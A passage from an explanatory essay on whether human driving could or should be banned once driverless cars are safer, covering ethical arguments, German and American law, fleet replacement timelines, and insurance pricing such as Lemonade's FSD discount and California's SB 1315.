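People who switch voluntarily save about 43 lives a year here. Banning the remaining manual cars saves about 5 more, equivalent to roughly 1,600 a year across the United States. After the voluntary switch but before a ban, human drivers would cover a tenth of the miles but cause more than a third of the third-party deaths, so they would probably attract a lot of resentment.

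An individual driver would be no more dangerous than before. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of killing a third party in that year, whether the other cars are manual or driverless. But the driver could now reduce this chance to about 1 in 83,000 by taking a driverless car.

In this example, a ban would save the most lives early on, when most people still drive and many couldn't afford to stop. By the time nearly everyone could easily comply, voluntary switching would already have saved most of those lives.

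### Is the extra risk large enough to forbid?

The most direct reply to the argument is that people already impose small risks on one another all the time. In *Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive*, Ratoff (2022) develops this into a case against any automated-driving mandate.

Ratoff starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may use power over individuals only to prevent harm to others. He takes "harm" to mean a violation of someone's rights, because if it meant any loss of wellbeing, the state could forbid a divorce that would make one partner miserable. He then argues that people who drive themselves violate nobody's rights, even when they could have used a driverless car. If so, the harm principle doesn't allow the state to stop them.

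Sparrow and Howard could answer that everyone has a right not to face unnecessary risks. Ratoff agrees that some such right exists and that it explains why reckless speeding is wrong. He defines a risk as unnecessary if some other activity offers the same benefits without it. Manual driving would then impose an unnecessary risk, but so would jogging on the pavement when you have a treadmill in the garage, because you might knock somebody over. Nobody thinks the jogger violates anyone's rights, so Ratoff concludes that the right protects people only from significant unnecessary risks, those above some threshold.

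To test whether manual driving would cross that threshold, Ratoff compares it with going for a drive just for fun. Someone who drives to work when a driverless car was available adds only the difference between the risk the manual trip imposes on other people and the smaller risk of the same trip in a driverless car. Someone who goes for an equally risky drive for fun, when they could have stayed at home, adds the whole risk of that drive. The drive to work therefore adds less risk, so if the drive for fun doesn't violate anyone's rights, the drive to work doesn't either. He finds it obvious that the drive for fun doesn't, because the chance of hurting anyone is so small.

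His figures make driving look more dangerous than it is. He puts the American death rate in 2014 at one death per 1.08 million miles, but his totals of 32,675 deaths and 3,026 billion miles give one per 93 million. The correction helps his case, since with the numbers in the example above, a 20-mile drive would have about a 1 in 8 million chance of killing a third party.

Ratoff acknowledges that Dorf and others may reject the harm principle and appeal to the greater good. He replies that such an appeal would justify too much. It would let the state imprison people who had attempted suicide, for their own safety, or confiscate 99.9 percent of Jeff Bezos's property if that made the world better overall. He is arguing only about the law, and he allows that people may have a moral duty to use driverless cars.

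Bhargava and Berkey would reject Ratoff's starting point. They accept that driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often wrong today, because it endangers others for a modest benefit. Readers who find that absurd will side with Ratoff on this point.

His threshold has a more serious problem. If the danger a pleasure drive poses to others falls below it, so does the extra danger from any bad habit that less than doubles that danger. The threshold would then probably protect a driver who goes slightly over the speed limit, or who signals turns by hand and refuses to use indicators. Ratoff believes that the state may forbid both. He says that speeding and hand signals add far more risk than manual driving would, but he gives no figures for hand signals, and his example of speeding is someone doing 150 miles per hour.

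His argument about drunk driving is stronger. A drunk who is four times as likely to crash as a sober driver adds three times the sober driver's risk, whereas choosing a manual car over a driverless one adds at most the sober driver's risk. This is a real weakness in the "drunk robot" comparison. Human drivers have more than five times Waymo's rate of injury crashes, a ratio that resembles drunk driving, but the extra danger is smaller because the driverless car's risk is so low to begin with.

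The indicator law seems justified even though it prevents only a small risk, because using an indicator takes almost no effort. This suggests that whether to ban a risk depends on what people would lose by avoiding it, as well as on its size. The argument for a ban therefore depends above all on the premise that a driverless car would serve people about as well as driving, at little extra cost. Ratoff himself accepts that some avoidable risks are wrong to take, and crash data can show how safe the machines are. *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles* calls such a duty an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. Crash data can't supply all of that evidence, because it doesn't measure what people would give up.

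### What else would the argument forbid?

If the same reasoning condemned much of what people now do on the roads, that would be a reason to doubt it. Bhargava and Berkey say it doesn't condemn motorcycling, because the principle concerns danger to others and motorcycles mainly endanger their riders. That seems right for now, but once driverless cars are everywhere, a motorcyclist who could use one would have to consider whether riding puts pedestrians at more risk.

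They also excuse most large SUVs, because these carry more and protect the people inside. They don't excuse someone who drives a Hummer through streets full of pedestrians when a smaller car would do, even if the Hummer is more fun. Excusing SUVs is generous, since it lets drivers make themselves safer partly by putting other people at greater risk.

By the same test, owning a fast car is not an offence. A sports car that stays within the speed limit may be no more dangerous to others than a family car, and less dangerous than a heavy pickup. Driving it very fast on a public road for fun, however, can be an offence. Müller and Gogoll note that even on stretches of the German Autobahn with no general speed limit, a driver can be liable for a crash in which excessive speed was a major factor.

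Pleasure drives are a hard case for supporters of a ban. Anyone who thinks a Sunday drive through the countryside is permissible today must think the pleasure justifies a small risk to strangers. If they also support a future ban, they need to explain why the same pleasure would stop justifying the same risk once everyone else is in a driverless car. They could say that the Sunday driver has always been in the wrong, which is roughly Bhargava and Berkey's view, or that standards should rise as safer options appear. Dorf argues the latter, noting that few cars had indicators before the 1940s but nobody would now let a manufacturer leave them out.

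### Freedom, skill and the open road

Matthew Crawford's *Why We Drive* (2020) is the fullest defence of driving as valuable in itself. Crawford, a political philosopher who rebuilds old cars, sees driverless cars as part of a wider change in which "the demands of competence give way to a promise of safety and ..." (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *Cultivating the Skills that Freedom Requires in Matthew Crawford's Why We Drive*, 2020). He thinks people learn about the world by acting on it, and become less capable when machines do everything for them. *The freedom of driving* (Appleyard, 2020) describes his admiration for London's taxi drivers, who memorise 25,000 streets.

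Crawford objects to what he calls "safetyism", the pursuit of lower risk no matter what is sacrificed, though he isn't against safety itself. He warns that a principle with no limit will eventually override everything else. He also distrusts policies that officials present as safety measures. One of his examples is Chicago, where an official took bribes for installing traffic cameras.

Part of Crawford's case is that drivers who let a partially automated car do most of the driving lose their skills, stop paying attention and react badly when the system fails. Sparrow and Howard agree, but conclude that engineers should take the human out of driving altogether. Crawford expects that response. He writes, in a passage Daramus (2021) quotes in *Book Review*, that automation has a "totalizing logic", because each remaining bit of human judgment looks like a fault to fix.

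Supporters of a ban usually reply that enthusiasts could drive on private tracks. Bhargava and Berkey add that nobody accepts the pleasure of drinking as an excuse for drunk driving. These replies address driving as a thrill, but Crawford also values the cooperation on public roads, which a track can't provide. Strangers with different aims constantly predict one another's movements and make room for one another. He thinks this cooperation depends on habits that take years to develop. In *Why We Drive*, he discusses Nazi Germany's failed attempt to do without speed limits and concludes, as quoted by UnHerd, that "a traffic community cannot be created by fiat".

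This is a real loss, and advocates of a ban tend to underestimate it. But driving also puts pedestrians and children at risk without their consent, and kills some of them. People can also practise the same virtues in other ways. A cyclist in city traffic has to judge, anticipate and negotiate at least as much as a driver, and poses far less danger to others.

The freedom to travel doesn't do much to justify manual driving either, because a driverless car also takes people where they want to go, provided that it really goes everywhere. In *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, Kranak (2020) tried to derive a right to drive from freedom of movement and other widely accepted rights, and concluded that it couldn't be done. He did find a case for such a right based on its consequences, but he thinks that the harm to others limits it to non-public roads.

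### Who would pay for a ban?

Many people will have to wait a long time before they can get a driverless car at little extra cost. Cars on American roads were 11.4 years old on average when Sparrow and Howard wrote, and many drivers buy theirs second-hand. A ban on all manual driving would leave some of them unable to get to work.

Bhargava and Berkey's own principle counts against such a ban. They note that a trip costing 25 percent more might be a modest burden for a rich person and a serious one for a poor person. The rich would therefore have a duty to stop driving before the poor did, and a law that applied to everyone at once would forbid some driving that wasn't wrong. For this reason, they would ban only new manual cars and leave the used market alone for a time. Even that could hurt people on low incomes, because a shortage of new manual cars would probably raise the price of used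 ones.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the present system is hard on the poor as well. People who can't afford a car, or can't drive because of age or disability, already depend on others. O'Malley expects driverless cars to reduce this inequality. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that new trips by older people, disabled people and people without licences could add up to 14 percent to total mileage, which suggests how much travel they now miss. Webber would go further and set taxi fares according to ability to pay. These are good replies only if the cheap service exists before the ban begins, because people who drive to work would need it immediately.

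A ban would be harder to apply in rural areas, because a taxi company has little reason to keep cars waiting in a village. A legislature could exempt those areas, but their roads are deadlier per mile, so the exemption would give up some of the largest potential safety gains.

### Dependence on companies

Crawford also worries about who would control the cars. He imagines one that takes you to your destination only after you watch advertisements, or that detours past a shop that wants your business. He argues that technology companies want the hour commuters now spend watching the road, and that driverless cars would let them sell it. He asks whether people want their most basic freedom of movement to depend on "the competence of large organizations".

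Strict privacy laws could prevent much of this, and modern manual cars collect plenty of data too. But Boeglin's *The Costs of Self-Driving Cars* argues that regulators can't deal with freedom, privacy and liability separately. For instance, if manufacturers must pay for crashes, they have a reason to keep monitoring and controlling the cars they have sold, so a rule that protects victims could leave passengers with less privacy.

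A mandate would make all of this worse because people who disliked the terms could no longer drive themselves. In 2017, a German government ethics commission called a legal duty to use fully automated transport ethically questionable under certain conditions, according to the German patent office, DPMA. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, argued in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that nobody should have to give up control of their car.

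If hackers or a faulty update disabled a whole fleet of self-driving cars, a country that had given up manual driving would have few other vehicles or skilled drivers to fall back on. A government could keep a reserve of both for emergencies, much as hospitals keep generators. It could also require several independent suppliers, so that one failure wouldn't stop every car. Estimates of the cost of a ban should include both measures.

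### Could something short of a ban do the job?

Governments could cut deaths without banning human driving. They could require speed limiters, automatic emergency braking or devices that stop a drunk person from starting the car. They could also take licences away from dangerous drivers sooner. A minority of drivers cause a large share of the deaths, so this might prevent many of them while leaving most people alone. Bhargava and Berkey suggest tax credits for driverless cars, extra taxes on manual ones and a programme to buy old cars from their owners, though they see these as steps towards a ban on new sales of manual cars.

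The public has often resisted such measures. Sparrow and Howard consider the objection that a society unwilling to accept speed limiters will hardly accept a ban on driving. They answer that people will have less sympathy for drivers who refuse driverless cars, because a driverless car frees them from a chore, while a limiter takes something away. That may be true of commuters, but the argument is unlikely to persuade someone who bought a car because they like driving it.

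Safer manual cars would also weaken the case for a ban. In the earlier example, banning the last tenth of manual driving saved about 1,600 lives a year nationally. If safety aids halved the number of third parties that manual cars kill, that figure would fall to about 600. A government might still reasonably decide that saving those lives justified a ban, but it would have to weigh them against restricting millions of drivers, most of whom would never have hurt anyone.

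Many drivers will feel they deserve an exemption because they are careful. Slotkin (2026) blames the illusion that we are all above-average drivers for slowing the adoption of driverless cars in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. But some people are much safer than average, and the risk they pose to others is what matters here. Suppose a careful driver with good safety aids kills 2 third parties per billion miles, compared with 6 for the average driver and 1.2 for a driverless car. Bhargava and Berkey would still call the careful driver's risk significantly higher than the driverless car's, since it is two-thirds greater. Over 10,000 miles, however, the difference is only about a 1 in 125,000 chance of killing someone, and most people accept bigger risks from their neighbours without complaint.

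A legislature could offer such drivers a special licence, with regular tests and a device in the car to record how they drive. Some of the people who most want to keep driving would hate the added surveillance. Another possibility is a car that lets a person steer but has an ADS that steps in to prevent a crash. If crash data showed that such a car was no more dangerous to other people than a driverless one, the argument for a ban would not apply to it.

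## Has any government moved to ban human driving, and could one do it?

As of December 2026, no country appears to have banned human driving on public roads, and no legislature appears to be considering a bill to do so. A few people have proposed bans for particular roads or districts, and some scholars have recommended a gradual national one. The bills now before American legislatures regulate what driverless cars may do, and several would restrict those cars rather than human drivers.

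### Laws that are easily mistaken for a ban

Many laws about self-driving cars only permit them. The SELF DRIVE Act would let manufacturers sell cars without steering wheels across the United States, and a House panel advanced it in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). That permission would not stop anyone from buying and driving a car with a steering wheel.

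Other laws require safety equipment in cars but still leave the driving to people. Since July 2024, for example, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include automatic emergency braking and a system that helps drivers keep to the speed limit. The driver can override the speed system or switch it off.

Some bills would require a human in a vehicle that drives itself. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026) would require this for commercial vehicles. Hanson (2026), in *Autonomous cars in Iowa would need human drivers under proposed bills*, reported on similar efforts in Iowa, which labour unions and trial lawyers supported. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that opposes the Colorado bill, noted in its testimony, *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks*, that no state had yet enacted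 such a ban for trucks and that California's governor had vetoed two attempts.

Only an automated-driving mandate would forbid people to drive. A law requiring every new car to have an automated driving system wouldn't be such a mandate if the owner could switch the system off and drive.

### What form could a ban take?

A legislature could apply the ban only to new cars by forbidding manufacturers to include a manual mode, even in cars that can drive themselves. This would be the least disruptive option for current drivers, who could keep their cars, but it would take effect slowly. In the United States, the federal government would probably make the rule for new cars, because it sets their safety standards. Any ban on driving older cars would probably come from the states, which license drivers and write most of the rules of the road.

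A government could also reserve certain lanes or districts for driverless cars. The most specific such proposal came in 2016, when a group of technology industry veterans suggested closing a 150-mile stretch of Interstate 5, between Seattle and Vancouver, to human drivers. According to IndustryWeek's *Robot Rides Could Put Human Motorists Off Roads* (2016), self-driving cars would start in the car-pool lanes and, over a decade, take over the whole road at peak times. Neither the American nor the Canadian government adopted the idea.

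The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, expects cities to begin by charging human drivers, but not driverless cars, to enter congested areas. Cities might later ban human driving in some of these areas, with car parks at the edge where people could switch to a driverless car. Owners of dual-mode cars could continue in their own cars by turning on the ADS.

Zones that ban human driving would be easier to introduce than a national ban because governments already decide which vehicles may use which roads. They keep horses off motorways, and many cities have closed their centres to cars. Enforcing the zones would be harder because a camera can read a number plate but can't easily tell whether a person or a computer is driving a dual-mode car. The car would have to record who was driving and let the authorities check.

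Stricter licensing could reduce human driving without banning it. Governments could test drivers more often and withdraw licences sooner. They could also stop issuing new licences but let existing drivers keep theirs, though an 18-year-old who passed the test just before the cut-off might still be driving more than sixty years later.

A general ban would be the quickest and most disruptive option. It would probably need exceptions for emergencies, off-road driving and places where no driverless car could operate. R Street says people will keep driving in poorly mapped areas.

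### How long would a rule for new cars take?

Dividing the number of cars in use by annual sales gives a rough estimate of how long it would take to replace them. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) put the number of cars and light trucks in use in the United States at 289 million. Mobility Global's *U.S. VEHICLE SALES UNLIKELY TO REGAIN PRE-PANDEMIC LEVELS THIS DECADE* (2026) forecasts 16.1 million sales for 2026. At that rate, manufacturers would need about 18 years to sell as many vehicles as are now on the road. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, did the same calculation for the whole world in 2015, using figures of 2 billion cars and 100 million built each year, which gives 20 years.

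This method wrongly treats every new car as a replacement for an old one. Americans scrap about 4.5 percent of their vehicles each year, or 13 million, so roughly 3 million of the new ones are additions. Even if every scrapped vehicle were human-driven, clearing today's fleet would take 22 years. It would take longer in practice, because people would also scrap some driverless cars after crashes and keep some old cars for decades.

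The table below compares the fastest case with a more realistic one. Both assume that the fleet stays the same size and that Americans keep scrapping 4.5 percent of it a year. The more realistic case uses a Weibull curve, a standard formula for how long machines last, fitted to an average vehicle age of 13 years. That is the current American average and a record, which a Toyota executive cited in *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity* (Kirchner, 2026).

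| Years after the rule begins | Share of cars still manual, if only manual cars are scrapped | Share still manual, realistic case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 56% |
| 15 | 33% | 37% |
| 20 | 10% | 22% |
| 30 | 0% | 5% |

In the realistic case, half the cars on the road would be driverless about 12 years after the rule began, and nine-tenths after about 26. If it began in 2040, more than a fifth of American cars would still be manually driven in 2060. The rule couldn't sensibly begin until manufacturers could supply driverless cars for the whole market, including places with snow and unpaved roads.

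The rule itself would probably slow the replacement of old cars, because people who wanted to go on driving would have a reason to repair the ones they had. Americans are already keeping their cars longer. The average age was only 10.4 years in 2008, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026), a Korean-language report that attributes the rise to expensive new cars, high interest rates and better durability. If an ADS added thousands of dollars to the price of a new car, more people would wait to buy one.

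A government could speed up the change by buying old cars. In IndustryWeek's article, Ron Medford, then director of safety at Google's self-driving car project, suggested a scheme like Cash for Clunkers, the 2009 programme that paid Americans to trade in inefficient cars. That programme removed about 680,000 cars for just under $3 billion, or roughly $4,200 each. At that price, buying the 64 million manual cars left after 20 years in the realistic case would cost about $270 billion, before inflation. Owners of valuable sports cars would be unlikely to accept so little.

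The timing would differ between countries. Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* (2026) puts the average American car at nearly twice that age. A fleet that has grown quickly is young even if people keep their cars for a long time, so China wouldn't necessarily replace its cars twice as fast. But fewer Chinese drivers would have a car old enough to need replacing when a rule began, so many might still be driving manual cars well into the rule's second decade.

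### Would the German constitution allow a ban?

Udo Di Fabio, a judge on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court from 1999 to 2011, believes people should be free to decide whether to give up the steering wheel. He told Volkswagen in an interview that the state must promote new technology if it greatly reduces accidents, but must not force citizens to entrust themselves to automated systems. CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* quotes the interview, and its journalist guesses that this view rests partly on the constitutional right to move freely around the country, though Di Fabio didn't name an article of the constitution.

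Di Fabio had earlier chaired the government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which argued that free people may decline to use a technology and that requiring automated driving would take away, among other things, the enjoyment of driving. It concluded that a general improvement in safety could not by itself justify a mandate, writing, "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom."

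The word "solely" in the commission's conclusion leaves room for a mandate with other reasons behind it. The commission's argument is also strongest against laws that protect people from themselves. It defends a citizen's freedom to make unreasonable choices, but one of its examples is an aggressive driving style, which endangers other people too. The commission says much less about the risk to others, which is the main argument for a ban.

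Its report is not law, and no German court has ruled on a ban. The closest guide may be a 1989 case about horse riding in forests. The Constitutional Court held that Article 2 of the constitution protects such riding as part of the general freedom of action, but it upheld a state law that kept riders to marked bridle paths. Driving for pleasure would probably have similar protection and limits. A law that closed city centres to human drivers would be much closer to the bridle-path rule than a national ban would.

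German courts also let the state impose some duties to protect others. In 2022 the Constitutional Court upheld a law that in effect requires children to be vaccinated against measles before they attend nursery. The state would have to show that a ban on human driving was proportionate, meaning that no milder measure would work as well and that the benefit justified the loss of freedom. That would be difficult while speed limiters, better driver training or a ban limited to cities could still prevent many of the same deaths.

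### Do Americans have a right to drive?

American courts recognise a constitutional right to travel between states, but they treat driving as an activity states may license. The Supreme Court accepted in *Hendrick v. Maryland* (1915) that states could require drivers to register their cars and obtain licences, because cars were dangerous to the public. In *Miller v. Reed* (1999), a Californian who couldn't renew his licence because he refused to give his social security number argued that the state had violated his right to travel. A federal appeals court rejected his claim because he could still travel by other means and had no fundamental right to drive.

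Drivers have some legal protection. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia had suspended a clergyman's licence after a crash without letting him argue that he wasn't at fault. He needed his car to reach the rural communities he served. The Supreme Court ruled that a state must give an individual a fair procedure before taking away a licence they may need for their work. This wouldn't necessarily stop a legislature from changing the rules for everyone.

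An American ban would therefore be easier to defend in court than a German one. A court would probably ask only whether the law had a reasonable connection to public safety, which is an easy test to pass. The outcome would be less certain if the law left people with no practical way to travel. The Californian could take a bus or ride with someone else, but a person in a remote area with no driverless service might have no alternative. A ban that came after driverless cars were available everywhere would avoid that problem, but owners might still demand compensation for cars they could no longer use on the road.

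Congress and the states could also create a right to drive by amending the Constitution. The Human Driving Association, founded in 2018 by the American writer and driver Alex Roy, wants such an amendment. It also wants every car to have a steering wheel, and it supports better driver education and stricter licensing. Its members don't oppose automation as such. Roy, who set a record in 2006 by driving from New York to Los Angeles in just over 31 hours, favours systems that help people drive more safely while leaving them in control. He later worked for Argo AI, which was developing self-driving cars.

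An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so this one has little chance unless a ban becomes a serious threat. The demand for stricter licensing is more practical, and it answers part of the safety argument. But a steering wheel in every car would not protect the right to drive if the law banned people from using it.

### Why have the predictions of a ban not come true?

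Musk made the best-known prediction of a ban on human driving in March 2015. Roberts (2015) reported in Fortune that he said people might outlaw driving "in the distant future" because it was too dangerous, and that he called a car driven by a person a "two-ton death machine". After the remark drew attention, he wrote on Twitter that Tesla strongly supported people's freedom to drive and always would. He added that the public might outlaw human driving once self-driving cars were safer, but that he hoped it wouldn't. R Street later cited him as saying that a ban might come "soon", although he had placed it in the distant future.

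Kristin Schondorf of the consultancy EY went further in the same 2016 article that described the Interstate 5 plan, saying that congested city centres such as London's, along with airports and college campuses, could outlaw human driving within five years. At the time, Ford's chief executive was promising robotaxis without steering wheels by 2021. Neither happened. A city can't realistically require people to use driverless cars before they are available there, and companies in London are still only testing them.

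The slow progress of self-driving technology explains much of the delay, but a ban would be difficult even if the cars were excellent. R Street argues that a ban would be too politically damaging to pursue, at least in the near term. People use their cars for more than commuting, and many bought them with loans of nearly six years. More than 230 million Americans hold a driving licence, so a ban would require most voters to give up driving.

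Americans have rejected a much smaller demand than a ban on driving. In the 1974 model year, federal rules led carmakers to fit most new cars with a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Fastening a belt took a few seconds and could save a life, but drivers hated the device, and before the end of 1974 Congress forbade regulators to require it. Seat belt laws succeeded later, when states began fining people who didn't wear them, so the public can come to accept a safety rule. But the episode suggests that voters may punish a government that acts before most of them agree.

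In *A Future without Human Driving*, the law professors Seidman and Gaon (2020) favour introducing a ban gradually, but even they expect history, habit and the symbolic importance of cars to slow public acceptance. They also see something democratic in driving. A licence is probably the most widely held permit that governments issue, and the road is one of the few places where people of every age, income and temperament have to deal with one another. Seidman and Gaon consider this a reason to move slowly, but they don't think it outweighs the deaths and congestion from human driving, at least in dense cities.

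Opinion polls are little help in judging whether voters would accept a ban, because pollsters mostly ask whether people would ride in a driverless car. Seidman and Gaon cite a 2018 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, in which 71 percent of people were afraid to ride in one. In AAA's 2025 survey, about six in ten drivers were still afraid and 13 percent said they would trust the car. People who are afraid to ride in a driverless car would presumably oppose a law that left them no other kind. But losing that fear wouldn't necessarily make them support a ban, since many people would take a robotaxi home from a bar and still want to drive themselves the next morning.

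## Could insurance and cost end manual driving without a ban?

Manual driving could become too expensive for most people even if no legislature banned it. Almost every American state makes drivers buy liability insurance, so drivers there have to pay what insurers charge. At today's prices, though, automation saves too little on insurance to make many people give up driving. Cheap robotaxis are a bigger economic threat, mainly to car ownership.

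### How does an insurer price a mile?

To set a premium, an insurer multiplies the number of crashes it expects a customer to have by the expected average cost of a crash, then adds its own expenses. Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who once advised Google's self-driving car project, gave round American figures in *Would we ever ban human driving?* (2014). Drivers had about one accident every 250,000 miles and paid about 6 cents a mile for insurance, so insurers collected roughly $15,000 for each accident. Templeton guessed that insuring a self-driving car might cost only 1 cent a mile, which would follow if it had a sixth as many accidents and the average accident cost the same.

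The cost of each accident might change. The economist Robert Hartwig, a former president of the Insurance Information Institute, expects automation to reduce the number of claims, but he told Grieve, in *This Auto Insurer Is Offering a ‘50% Discount’ to Customers*, that other things will not stay equal. For example, cars with more cameras and sensors cost more to repair. Part of every premium also covers theft, hail and other losses unrelated to who is driving. If the manufacturer becomes liable for crashes, the owner's premium will fall, but the manufacturer will probably recover the money through the price of the car or its software.

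Insurers also need evidence before they change their prices. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies wants credible data on how often automated cars cause losses, why, and what the repairs cost. One company has already changed its prices without waiting for such data.

### Lemonade's half-price miles

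In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade announced a discount of about 50 percent on each mile driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). The discount started in Arizona and then expanded to Oregon, Indiana and Colorado. In October, Lemonade (2026) extended it to Teslas with older computers. Lemonade calls the product Autonomous Car insurance, but FSD is a Level 2 system, so the customer has to supervise every discounted mile.

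On its website, Lemonade attributes the discount to Tesla's own safety data, which it says show that FSD miles are twice as safe as manual ones. Lemonade also collects detailed data from each customer's car. In remarks quoted in Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount*, Lemonade's president, Shai Wininger, said the 50 percent reflected the improvement in "you as a driver using this technology", not the technology driving by itself. The discount therefore doesn't show how a Tesla would perform without a person supervising it.

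Tesla's data are also disputed. Reuters reported that the company had counted only crashes that set off airbags in its own cars, but counted crashes that needed a tow truck in other cars, which made the other cars look worse. Outside analysts told Reuters that Teslas using FSD went about three times as far between crashes as typical cars, not ten times as Tesla claimed. Even the lower figure may mislead an insurer, because a typical car is older than a Tesla and has fewer safety features. A more useful comparison is between FSD and the same owners driving the same Teslas by hand on similar roads. The roads need to be similar because owners who use FSD on easy roads and drive the hard ones themselves will make the software look safer than it is.

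Tesla's own insurance arm was more cautious. When Lemonade launched its offer, Tesla's discount for using FSD was at most 10 percent and applied only to some types of cover.

Lemonade's discount is also smaller than it sounds because it applies only to the per-mile charge. One Arizona driver posted a quote with a base premium of $98.64, plus about 10 cents per manual mile and 5 cents per FSD mile. The table treats the base premium as a monthly charge because Lemonade bills these policies monthly, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026). FSD costs another $99 a month.

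| Monthly cost | Commuter, 1,000 miles | Weekend driver, 200 miles |
|---|---|---|
| All miles manual | $198.64 | $118.64 |
| 80% of miles on FSD | $158.64 | $110.64 |
| Insurance saving | $40 (20%) | $8 (7%) |
| Net result after paying for FSD | $59 worse off | $91 worse off |

At these prices, a driver would have to cover 1,980 miles a month on FSD, or nearly 24,000 a year, for the discount to pay for the subscription. Maya Prosor, Lemonade's chief business officer, told Grieve that some customers were saving 30 to 40 percent. With the Arizona quote, a driver would need almost 1,500 miles a month, all on FSD, to save even 30 percent, so those customers presumably had different quotes or were comparing Lemonade with their previous insurer. Other drivers reported online that Lemonade quoted them more than they were already paying.

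A manual mile still costs 10 cents under the offer, so it doesn't obviously penalise manual driving. But Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, calls the discount marketing. He compares it to a shop that lists a $4 box of cereal at $8 and then sells it at half price. If he is right, manual drivers are paying a surcharge that Lemonade describes as the normal price.

### California's Drive My Car Act

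In February 2026, Christopher Cabaldon, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1315, the Drive My Car Act, to outlaw such surcharges before they appeared. It would have barred insurers from raising a customer's premium or refusing coverage because the customer chose not to use an automated system or used it only rarely. The state could have fined insurers up to $10,000 per violation, and policyholders could have sued.

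Cabaldon argued that no statute stopped an insurer from penalising people for driving their own cars instead of paying for a subscription, according to the Senate Committee on Insurance's *Drive My Car Act* (2026). He pointed out that Tesla had replaced its standard driver assistance with a paid subscription, and that an insurer in other states was already rewarding people for using such a system. He argued that drivers couldn't refuse a bad offer by going uninsured, because the law requires them to have insurance.

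The California Department of Insurance replied that insurers already couldn't do what he feared. Under Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, they must base car premiums mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience. They may add other factors only if the elected Insurance Commissioner has adopted them, and the use of automated driving isn't on the list. The Department also warned that the bill would intrude on the Commissioner's powers and invite lawsuits, because the legislature can amend Proposition 103 only by a two-thirds vote and only to further its purposes.

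The current rules protect manual drivers, but a future Commissioner could change them without asking the legislature. They appear to prohibit both a surcharge and a discount like Lemonade's.

Three insurance trade associations opposed the bill. They said that no insurer was known to be charging extra for manual driving, and that actuaries hadn't yet agreed whether systems sold as "full self-driving" reduced losses. They thought this uncertainty justified scrutiny by the regulator but not a ban, which would have stopped insurers from using the evidence even if it later turned out to be good.

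The bill had other weaknesses. It covered only Levels 3 to 5, so it probably wouldn't have applied to Tesla's FSD, the system behind the discount that worried Cabaldon. It also forbade price increases without clearly forbidding discounts. An insurer could have raised everyone's premium and given a discount to people who used automation, which would have had the same effect as a surcharge on manual driving.

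The insurance committee passed the bill 6–0 on 8 April, but Cabaldon removed the restrictions on insurers five days later. The amended bill only required carmakers to tell the Department and insurers about software updates to automated and driver assistance systems. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Drive My Car Act* (2026) recorded no opposition to this version, and the Senate passed it 38–0 in May.

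In June the bill changed again and no longer dealt with insurance. The new version required carmakers to let drivers switch off driver assistance or an ADS wherever they had previously been able to drive manually, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Cabaldon wanted to stop carmakers from taking manual control away from owners through an update the owners might not notice. Tesla objected that the rule assumed a human driver would be present, which would hinder owners who wanted to convert a manual car into a driverless one.

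Nobody voted against the bill, but it never reached a final vote. CalMatters' *SB 1315* (2026) shows that the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on 30 August at the request of Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry. The legislature's two-year session ended in November, so Cabaldon would have to introduce a new bill.

### Would manual premiums actually rise?

Manual driving doesn't become more expensive to insure just because automated driving gets cheaper. If a driver crashes as often as before and the crashes cost the same, the insurer's costs for that driver haven't changed. An insurer that raised prices anyway to make up for lost business would risk losing its remaining customers to a competitor.

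However, the risk itself could rise or fall. Manual drivers should have fewer crashes as the cars around them get better at avoiding collisions. But a collision with a driverless car might cost more, because the manual driver's insurer would have to pay for the other car's sensors. Premiums would also rise if courts came to treat manual driving as negligent, as Sparrow and Howard predict.

Premiums also depend on who keeps driving. Suppose careful drivers cost an insurer 4 cents a mile and risky drivers 8 cents, and each group drives half the miles. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone 6 cents. The table shows what happens when three-quarters of one group stop driving, for a commuter who drives 12,000 miles a year and a weekend driver who drives 2,000.

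| | Price per mile | Commuter, per year | Weekend driver, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, at the start | 6.0 cents | $720 | $120 |
| Manual, after most careful drivers leave | 7.2 cents | $864 | $144 |
| Manual, after most careful drivers leave and other cars prevent a fifth of the remaining losses | 5.8 cents | $691 | $115 |
| Manual, after most risky drivers leave | 4.8 cents | $576 | $96 |
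| Automated, on Templeton's guess | 1.0 cent | $120 | $20 |

When the careful drivers leave, the price rises by a fifth, and a modest improvement in the surrounding cars is enough to cancel the increase. An insurer that can tell the groups apart, for example by recording how customers brake, could keep charging careful drivers 4 cents. Insurers are already getting better at this, but drivers may have to accept monitoring to get a fair price.

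Templeton expects risky drivers to give up manual driving first, because drunk people will let a car take them home. Robotaxis' record so far partly supports this, since much of Waymo's safety benefit comes from replacing human drivers late at night. Private driverless cars could instead draw safer drivers away first, because the cars will be expensive initially and people who can afford a new car may well be safer drivers than those who buy an old one. It is not yet clear which effect will be larger.

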